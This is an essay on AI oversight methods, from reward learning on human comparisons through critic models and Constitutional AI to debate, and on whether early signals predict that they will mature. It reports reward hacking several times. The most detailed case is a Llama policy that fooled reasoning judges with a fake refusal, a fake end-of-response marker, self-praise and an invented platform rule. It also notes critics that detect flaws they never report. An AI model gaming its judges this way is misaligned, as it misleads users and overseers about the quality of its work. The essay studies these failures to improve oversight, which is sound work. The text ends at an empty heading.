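# Early signals that an unrunnable AI oversight method will become usable

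## What makes an oversight idea unrunnable, and which signals might show that it will mature

An AI oversight method is a procedure for judging or rewarding an AI system's behaviour, including behaviour that people cannot easily check unaided. Some of these methods were proposed years before anyone could run them. A well-known example is debate, in which two AI systems argue in plain language in front of a judge, who picks the winner. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), no model could hold such an argument. They conceded that dialogue models were still "far from human performance", and OpenAI's post announcing the idea, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), called the language modelling of the day "insufficient for this task".

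By 2026, AI models could argue persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded more reliably than world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose the issue and researched it in advance. But as far as the public record shows, debate has not become standard practice at AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a protocol of this kind in production.

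In 2018, an observer trying to predict whether debate would ever be usable could look at a toy experiment with images, the price of human judging, the pace of progress in language models, and a set of proposed experiments. It is an open question whether such evidence predicts anything.

### Training by reward, and why people cannot check everything

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy acts and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody can write down a score for most of what people want from an AI system, so these tasks need a judge, a person or model whose verdict serves as the evaluation or the reward.

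*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this with ordinary people as judges. The judges watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on those predictions. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

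A policy trained this way learns whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the judge intended. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. Christiano and colleagues saw it when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a current form, in which the judge is a language model with no reference answer and the policy gets better at convincing it without getting better at answering the questions.

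People could catch this if they checked everything, but they can't, because an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work and may work outside the reviewer's expertise (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

The first problem already occurs in ordinary software companies. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the share of changes that got a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, though He and colleagues caution that such measures miss slower damage. This was also a single company, unusually keen on AI and with no limit on its AI budget. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of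 the Loop* (2026), checking only finished work does not reliably catch AI systems' errors anyway, and thorough testing of agents that take many steps costs more than most deployers can afford.

More reviewers, or automated ones, might handle the volume of work, but a lack of expertise is harder to fix. When the overseer gap, the difference in ability between the overseen model and its judge, is wide, additional judges of the same kind may all miss the same mistake. Debate was meant to address this problem, since following an argument may take less ability than producing one.

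### Four obstacles

An oversight method is unrunnable at a given date if nobody can execute it as proposed. This can happen for four quite different reasons.

One reason an oversight method can be unrunnable is that models lack a capability it needs, which we call its prerequisite capability. Debate, for example, needed models that could argue in plain language, and in 2018 there were none.

Cost can also make an oversight idea unrunnable. Christiano and colleagues called the direct use of human feedback as a reward "prohibitively expensive", because a person would have had to judge all of the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that their systems needed. Their learned predictor cut the amount of human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. They estimated that an Atari run then cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 in labour. OpenAI's post warned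 that even if people could afford debate, it could lose out to cheaper and less safe methods, because agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained simply to answer.

Tooling can also be missing. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had difficulty making parts with the right precision. It also discusses backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, which it dates to 1963. Suitable hardware came some four decades later, in the form of graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that recognised cats; a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. For most of those four decades neural networks looked unpromising, and nobody could tell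 from their poor results that the hardware was at fault.

The last obstacle is a missing idea, where nobody knows a procedure that would work even with excellent models, a large budget and good tools. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives a small example. When checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, it helps to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's. Someone had to think of that procedure. Waiting for stronger judges would not have fixed the flaw, because neither a bigger judge nor a more varied panel of judges makes the supervision trustworthy in such cases.

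General progress in AI can supply missing capabilities, lower prohibitive costs and fill gaps in tooling, because better models, cheaper computing and better software arrive whether or not anyone is working on oversight. It does not supply a missing idea, or at least not on a predictable schedule. AI systems may eventually do this research themselves, but price trends can't be used to predict when a particular insight will come. The obstacles also occur together, and as Hooker says of inventions generally, a single missing factor is enough to make one fail.

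### Levels of use

"Usable" is a loose word, and a method can be usable for one purpose and hopeless for another. Four levels separate the cases:

1. The method runs. Somebody has executed it as proposed, with every part present.
2. It beats its baseline in training. A policy trained with the method does better than one trained with the simpler supervision it would replace.
3. It helps make a deployed model, one that people outside the laboratory use.
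4. It holds where the overseen model exceeds the overseer and no answer key exists.

Each method in the later sections gets a grade on this scale, as of late 2026. Engineers have used similar scales before. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) rates a machine learning system at the level of its least mature part. The same rule is sensible here, so a debate method with fluent debaters but an unreliable judge counts as immature.

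Two common kinds of experiment provide weaker evidence than they seem to. An inference-time test runs a protocol with existing models without training them on the outcome. It can establish level 1 but cannot establish level 2, because it leaves out the pressure that training puts on a policy to produce outputs the judge wrongly rewards. In a stand-in test, people or weaker models play a role meant for a system that does not yet exist. This kind of test cannot establish even level 1, though it may still be informative.

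Level 4 is hard to demonstrate because there is no answer key against which to count errors. Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge, so that the debaters know more than the judge without being smarter. The experimenter still has the answer key, so this setup only simulates level 4.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 also explains some confusion over the term "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits* cites a 2016 definition, which is about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition, which is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A method at level 3 can meet the first definition, but only a method at level 4 meets the second.

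### Four readiness signals

A readiness signal is something that can be observed before a method is usable and that someone takes as evidence that it will become usable. The signal has to be observable beforehand because, once a method has succeeded, almost anything in its past can look like a sign that it would succeed. Four candidate signals come up repeatedly, and each needs a definition strict enough that the signal could be absent.

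| Signal | Present when | Absent when |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale results that improve with scale | The method has run at three or more sizes of model, data or compute, and its lead over the baseline grows with size | Somebody ran a well-tuned series of sizes, and the lead shrank, reversed or followed no trend |
| A falling cost curve | Three or more dated prices exist for the same unit of oversight at the same quality, and they fall | The price is flat or rising, or falls only because quality does |
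| A prerequisite capability on trend | The proposal names the capability, dated measurements of it exist, and their trend reaches the required level by a stated year | The measurements are flat or head for a level that is too low, or the proposal depends on no capability that anyone can name |
| A written path to implementation | A public document sets out the steps from the present state to a working method, with a test for each step | The proposal ends in a hope, or in open questions with no order and no tests |

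Each row has a third possibility, that nobody looked for the signal. An experiment at a single size leaves the first signal unknown, and counting that as absence would be a mistake.

The first signal uses the method's lead over the baseline because raw accuracy tends to rise with any better model and so is weak evidence about the method. But the lead can still make a method look more or less promising than it is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language-model tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. The last pattern, which they call "breakthrough", is a problem for forecasting because results from small models don't indicate how large ones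 will perform. Scaling can also depend on the experimental setting, as with one question-answering task that improved smoothly in one group's experiments and erratically in another's.

A trend may also seem to be missing because the experimenters tried too few training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models under many combinations of settings. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were far more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so quick, small tests are the most likely to miss a real trend. Neither study looked at oversight methods, but a debate or a trained judge has more components than plain language modelling, so it would be surprising if its trends were easier to detect.

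Requiring three prices rules out one-off drops in cost. Christiano and colleagues, for example, achieved a thousandfold saving with a single technique, but noted that further savings on human labels would bring diminishing returns because computing already cost about as much as the labour.

The danger with capability signals is measuring a similar capability instead of the one the method needs. The 2026 persuasion experiments show that models can persuade people. But debate needs the judge to end up on the side of the correct answer, and models could become more persuasive for years without judges doing so any more often. The experimenters traced the models' advantage to how much information they could produce quickly, and that much information may well hinder a debate judge. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

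A written path has the opposite weakness: it is cheap. Anyone can produce one, including people whose method will never work.

### Measuring what a signal is worth

A signal is useful to the extent that it turns up more often before success than before failure. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{became usable})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{did not})}$$

A forecaster can use the ratio by converting the prior probability of success into odds, multiplying those odds by the ratio, and converting the result back into a probability. A signal with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability, however often it occurs.

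In an invented example, ten methods became usable and ten came to nothing. Eight of the successes had shown the signal beforehand, and so had six of the failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If a new proposal starts with a 20% chance of becoming usable (odds of 0.25), seeing the signal raises the odds to 0.33 and the probability to only 25%, even though the signal preceded 80% of the successes. Raising the probability to 50% would require a ratio of 4, which would mean that only two of the ten failures had shown the signal.

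The signal's absence is a little more informative in this example. Two of the successes and four of the failures lacked the signal, for a ratio of 0.5, so the estimate for a proposal without it drops from 20% to about 11%. With so few cases, none of these figures is solid. If one more failure had shown the signal, its presence would have raised the estimate only to 22%.

Four signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the proposal's probability from 20% to about 44% if they were independent. They probably aren't, because falling costs and a capability on trend can both result from the same general progress in AI. Someone who counts that progress twice will be overconfident.

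Studying only successful methods can make a signal look predictive when it isn't. Successes are easier to study because they have papers and products attached to them, while most failures get little attention. Suppose a historian finds the signal in eight of ten successes and concludes that it strongly predicts success. If all ten failures also showed the signal, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.8, and seeing the signal should lower the historian's estimate that a method will mature.

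Medicine has data on how often promising early research matures. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* summarises a follow-up of 101 articles in leading basic-science journals that had promised a major clinical application. About twenty years on, 27 of the technologies had gone through a randomized trial and 19 had at least one positive result, but only five were in licensed use and one in wide use. The paper also describes a comparison of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human trials had looked no better in animals than those that researchers dropped. Anyone who examined only the treatments that advanced might have credited their encouraging animal results for the advance. In the follow-up of the 101 articles, technologies whose original report had industry authors reached human trials at a tenfold higher rate. This may have depended more on who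 was willing to pay for a trial than on whether the treatment worked.

A search for early signals should include the failures as well as the successes. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*, a study protocol, plans to compare the early features of therapies that reached patients with those of therapies that did not. It cites earlier estimates of a 5–10% success rate for the most promising laboratory findings. A similar comparison can be made for oversight methods by taking a fixed list of proposals from 2020 and checking in 2026 which became usable.

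## From human preference labels to models that judge other models

Reward learning from human comparisons is the clearest case of an oversight method that matured. In 2017 researchers used it to train simulated robots to move, and by the end of 2022 it was part of ChatGPT's training. It also made AI judges easier to develop, because a model can replace the humans who compare outputs while the rest of the procedure stays the same.

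### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers trained policies from human ratings before 2017, but on much smaller problems. Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2012 and 2014 on systems with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while some of the robots they simulated had dozens.

In their system, a network called the reward model predicts which of two clips a person will choose. It keeps training on new comparisons while the policy trains on its predictions. People can also call two clips equal or decline to compare them.

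The reward model gets numbers out of comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the policy observes and does at moment $t$, and $\hat{r}$ is the estimated reward. The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers clip 1. If the estimated rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, that probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people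 answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward. Policies trained with 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The learned reward may have given them more useful guidance along the way.

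Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the policy beat its reinforcement learning baseline because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Across these experiments, people judged less than 1% of the policies' interactions with their environments. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each task took them between 30 minutes and five hours.

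The four readiness signals gave a forecaster little to go on in 2017. The robot results improved with more labels, but there was only one price, which could not show a trend. The paper neither discussed language models nor set out steps towards training them. Even insiders doubted the method. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike recalls thinking it "reasonably likely that it wouldn't really work". He was thinking of generative adversarial networks, which also train two networks against each other and took researchers several years to make stable.

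### From video clips to text

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied nearly the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a language model already trained on example summaries. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict the log odds that one was better, and the language model was trained to score highly on the reward model. Leike considered this the first convincing evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on language models. What makes a good summary is fuzzy, and in his view nobody before this had clearly shown at scale that AI systems could learn fuzzy goals.

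InstructGPT followed in March 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used human comparisons to train GPT-3, its large language model, to follow written instructions. Many of the prompts came from people using earlier versions through OpenAI's developer interface. According to Leike's essay, the training took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have judged every episode. It raised human preference scores as much as making the model over a hundred times larger would have. Leike writes that he would have been amazed if the training had matched even a fivefold increase in model size.

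InstructGPT came four years and nine months after the robot experiments, although the core algorithm hardly changed. The method had to wait for better language models, because comparisons can improve a model only if it already writes text worth comparing, and none did this well in 2017. Large language models also start with detailed knowledge of what people want, as Leike points out, so the labels only had to bring it out. These models came from general progress in AI, and no forecaster could have predicted their arrival from the robot experiments.

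### Recursive reward modeling

RLHF works only as well as people can judge the outputs. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a way around this while most of them were at DeepMind. They called it recursive reward modeling:

1. People train an assistant, $A_1$, with ordinary reward learning on a task that they can judge.
2. $A_1$ helps people evaluate the outputs of a more capable model, $A_2$, which trains on these assisted judgements.
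3. $A_2$ helps people evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. People would take far too long to read a whole novel for each reward, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the assistants with ordinary reward learning.

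The proposal assumes that models can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for some tasks. A yes-or-no question is about as hard to check as to answer, though also asking for an explanation makes checking easier. Leike gives another exception in a later essay, where he notes that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He adds that outputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones.

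Leike and colleagues did not know whether errors would accumulate, with small mistakes by $A_1$ causing larger ones in the training of $A_2$. They also saw a risk in dividing up the evaluation. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, the new model can optimise that aspect in any direction.

Nobody could run this in 2018, because no model could give useful help with judging a novel or a research paper. Most readiness signals were unknown or absent. Reward learning had worked in games, but nobody had tried the recursive part at any scale. The proposal described what assistants should do but cited no measurements of how close models were to doing it. It matched five expected challenges to ten possible approaches, but gave neither an order for the steps nor a test for each one. It also warned readers not to treat the research direction as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

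Leike and colleagues also warned that a policy can exploit its reward model, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They reproduced an Atari experiment in which researchers had frozen a fully trained reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the policy's real game score fell sharply.

### Models that write criticism

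A critic is a model that points out flaws in an answer to help or persuade the judge. Critics are the simplest kind of assistant for recursive reward modeling, and OpenAI researchers had a working one three years and seven months after the 2018 proposal. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate people's criticisms of summaries.

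In the main experiment, labellers received a long passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. They had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could, and some also saw eight criticisms from the model. Labellers with this help found about 50% more flaws.

A longer list might only mean that labellers had accepted bad criticisms. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Labellers with assistance found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, at 71% and 73%.

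This is good evidence that critics help people who could have found the flaws themselves, but weaker evidence about flaws that people cannot find. Labellers were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and Leike suggests in his essay that the gain may be partly because labellers "aren't actually that careful".

Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different capability. Human raters found the larger models' criticisms helpful more often, even when each model criticised its own summaries and the larger models' summaries were harder to fault. Large models could use criticisms to improve their summaries, while small ones gained little or nothing. The trend was similar but less consistent on synthetic tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting. They concluded that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible",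 and they saw no strong reason to think the improvement with size was a fundamental trend.

This only partly supplies the readiness signal that the 2018 proposal lacked, because the strict definition requires a growing lead over a baseline. The experiment with labellers used only the best model, so it cannot show whether their gain grew with model size. For revising summaries, the researchers found that a simpler method, having the model write several revisions without any criticism and keeping the best, may have worked better for the same amount of computing.

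However, when they compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was, they found no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. A model might therefore detect problems that it never reports. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small but was worried that it did not shrink.

### Written principles in place of human labels

Six months later, *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described a method in which the model's own judgement supplied part of the reward. The method trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote only a short list of principles, called the constitution.

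The training has two stages. In the first, the model answers harmful requests, uses a principle to criticise and revise its answers, and is then trained on the revisions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. This stage is an example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward comes from a model's judgments. One motive was speed, since changing the assistant's objective no longer required new human labels. Another was to study simple ways of using AI systems to supervise other ones.

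The method required a model that could apply a written rule to a piece of text, and signs of this ability had appeared earlier in 2022. In April, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported a language model that revised its summaries according to written human comments and then trained on the best revisions. With only 100 comments, it produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time. For a model trained on its own unrevised summaries, the figure was 44%. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the model trained with feedback 57% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. In June, Saunders and colleagues showed that models could also write useful criticisms.

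The paper that proposed Constitutional AI also reported its first successful run, so there was no period in which anyone could have forecast when the method would become usable. This makes it a poor test of the readiness signals. Some would count it as a late implementation of older ideas about AI-assisted oversight, but that depends on how much of the original proposal a partial version has to keep to count.

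### CriticGPT

In 2022 the AI critics were still clearly less helpful than human critics. Two years later, OpenAI's CriticGPT was better than paid reviewers at finding errors in computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it with RLHF (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024), whereas the 2022 critics had only imitated human examples. On code with errors that models had made naturally, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of that data was not code and so differed from what CriticGPT was trained on.

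CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did by itself and reported fewer false ones.

Recursive reward modeling was proposed in 2018, and the capability it needed was available for at least one practical job five years and eight months later. In hindsight, the improvement with model size in 2022 was an encouraging sign, but the task and the training method both changed afterward, so it is hard to say how much of the later gain came from size. The results measure how well people and models find errors, but they do not show that a policy trained on better-checked labels behaves better, as level 2 would require.

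### Policies that fool their judges

AI judges are now common in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Meta) describes RLHF and RLAIF as the predominant way to train models on tasks whose outputs can't be checked directly. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, had seemed especially promising as judges because they score well on tests of judging. The paper examines whether they also make better judges during training.

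The researchers used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge, which stood in for the true preferences that training should satisfy. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, and most of the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They then trained three small language models as policies on the small judges' scores, and gpt-oss-120b graded the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

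All the policies trained on non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. Their training judges eventually gave most of them the maximum score, while gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. With bigger non-reasoning judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, with slow gains for 700 to 1,000 training steps and much faster gains after that.

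The judges' test results before training did not predict which of them would work:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 = perfect) | Rating of the trained policies by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as the policies hacked the reward |
| The same, with a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell as the policies hacked the reward |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without the large model's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Stayed low as the policies hacked the reward |
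| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the large model | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the large model | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The two judges with agreement of about 86 led to opposite outcomes, and the judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of the failures. Checking a judge against a fixed set of answers is an inference-time test, and here it did not show which judges would succeed. Judges that reasoned longer produced better-rated policies. Those that wrote about 980 tokens (word fragments) per verdict did best, followed by those that wrote 200 and then those that wrote 43.

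The high ratings were also worthless. When the researchers read the outputs of the best-studied policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it no longer followed users' instructions. When asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, it generated a refusal on the grounds that the platform prohibited writing essays, followed by a fake end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy banning exactly this request. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

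This worked on the large judge even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such tricks. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was the judge on a different test. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares answers with those of a baseline system, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts, close to OpenAI's much more capable o3.

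The Llama policy was never trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores. It learned to fool a small judge that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and the same trick worked on gpt-oss-120b. Policies built on other models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so the result may depend on the starting model. Judges newer than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might also catch this trick. Even so, a weak policy fooled judges far stronger than itself.

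Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial examples, updating their instructions during training, and combining several judges. Another possible remedy is to train a second model to argue against the policy, as in debate.

### Weak critics and stronger models

A model that is too weak to judge might still be a useful critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a small model criticise a larger one. The small model does not need the right answer to suggest, for example, that a condition is missing or that the larger model should check a boundary case.

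The first experiment involved no training. A 14-billion-parameter model answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answer, and the larger model revised it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model working alone got at least one of 16 attempts right on 83.8% of questions, compared with 90.4% when it had the critic. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the figure rose from 77.8% to 90.8%.

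The criticism explains only part of the improvement. The researchers also tested criticisms that they chose, where possible, because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, these removed the whole gain, which suggests the quality of the criticism matters there. On IFEval, the larger model still reached 88.0% with them, so most of the improvement on that test seems to come from having a second try.

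During training, the larger model produces several answers to each question and revises them after receiving criticisms from the smaller model. The system keeps a criticism only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The larger model then learns to predict the same next words without seeing the criticism as it would if it saw it. Jin and colleagues repeat this with new answers and criticisms in each round.

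On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to it. The GPQA result was much less stable. Another pair of models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 129 questions, and the researchers tested the larger one on 121 others. Its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, a gain of about five questions, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The peak was the best of ten checkpoints on the same 121 questions, so part of the gain may be luck.

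Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models whose work is too hard for the supervisor to judge. But checking the revised answers requires an answer key, or some other reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Their experiments show that a weak critic can help a stronger model use knowledge it already has. They do not test whether the critic could replace the answer key.

### Levels of use in late 2026

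Reward learning from human comparisons is at level 3. It has run as proposed since 2017, made language models much better at following instructions, and helped produce InstructGPT and ChatGPT. It does not reach level 4 because the reward model learns from human choices, including mistaken ones. McAleese and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as "fundamentally limited" by people's ability to evaluate outputs correctly.

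AI judging is also at level 3, since Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train its Claude assistants. But the judge is the least mature part of these systems and is far from level 4, which requires it to withstand a policy more capable than itself. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, strong judges failed against a much weaker policy.

None of these experiments brings recursive reward modeling to level 1. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues built assistants that help people evaluate, which is half of one round. Jin and colleagues trained a stronger model with help from a weaker one, but used correct answers where the proposal uses human judgement. Experiments that split a large task into smaller ones are similar, but researchers usually class them as iterated amplification. In a full round, people would judge a new model's outputs with an assistant's help and train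 the new model on those judgements. To reach level 2, that model would also have to do better than one trained on unassisted judgements.

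## Debate tested with toy problems, people and untrained models

Unlike the assistants in recursive reward modeling, the two models in a debate compete, each earning reward by showing that the other is wrong. Researchers spent years testing debate with substitutes for trained debaters, using a game with images, human debaters, and language models that hadn't been trained to debate.

### How the game works

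In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two copies of a model see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That copy wins and the other loses. The models learn through self-play, where a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

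Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but can follow each reply. The debate doesn't cover Bali's beaches or the weather in Hawaii, because each side attacks only the point that the other's case depends on. A single line of argument is enough if both sides choose their moves well. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a professional's moves at Go can get a good idea of which player is better by watching one game.

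The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent can win by exposing one flaw, even if the liar's other arguments stand. If the claim holds, models trained to win will learn to be honest. Both debaters may defend the same answer, since the rules don't require either to lie. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test in each setting.

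They supported it with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Suppose a fast algorithm $H$ replaces the human judge and answers yes or no to a question $q$. On its own, $H$ can answer only easy questions, which make up the class P. If a model may show it one statement, such as a worked solution, $H$ can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, the class NP. This corresponds to ordinary reward learning. Debate adds an opponent and more turns:

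$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a reply ($x_2$), and so on until $H$ answers yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both players play perfectly, the same fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

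Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice must state how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does only simple arithmetic and one primality test, yet Alice can't beat a perfect opponent with a false total.

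Bob has to know which half is wrong, and a real opponent may not. Barnes and Christiano also warned in 2020 of obfuscated arguments, which are so long and complicated that an honest debater cannot refute them concisely.

### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole image. They trained it in advance to name a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it got 59.4% right. Another judge, which saw only four pixels, got 48.2%.

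The two players saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. For each image, the experimenters tried all nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them worked. They also ran a harder version, in which the liar did not commit to a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

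| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar does not commit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate made the judge much more accurate, but requiring the liar to commit accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and over two thirds with four. Most of the lies that still worked involved an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented an honest player from showing the judge a blank space where an 8 would have ink.

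The experiment could not show whether debate works in language. The players could only reveal pixels from the image, so the judge never saw false evidence, as it could in a debate with words. The judge also had no prior opinions, and the players could not use words to flatter or confuse it. They chose each pixel with a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations, rather than by learning to debate. The search had full access to the judge's network, which no debater has with a human judge. Six months later, Leike and colleagues called the result promising but asked whether honesty keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

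### People in place of models

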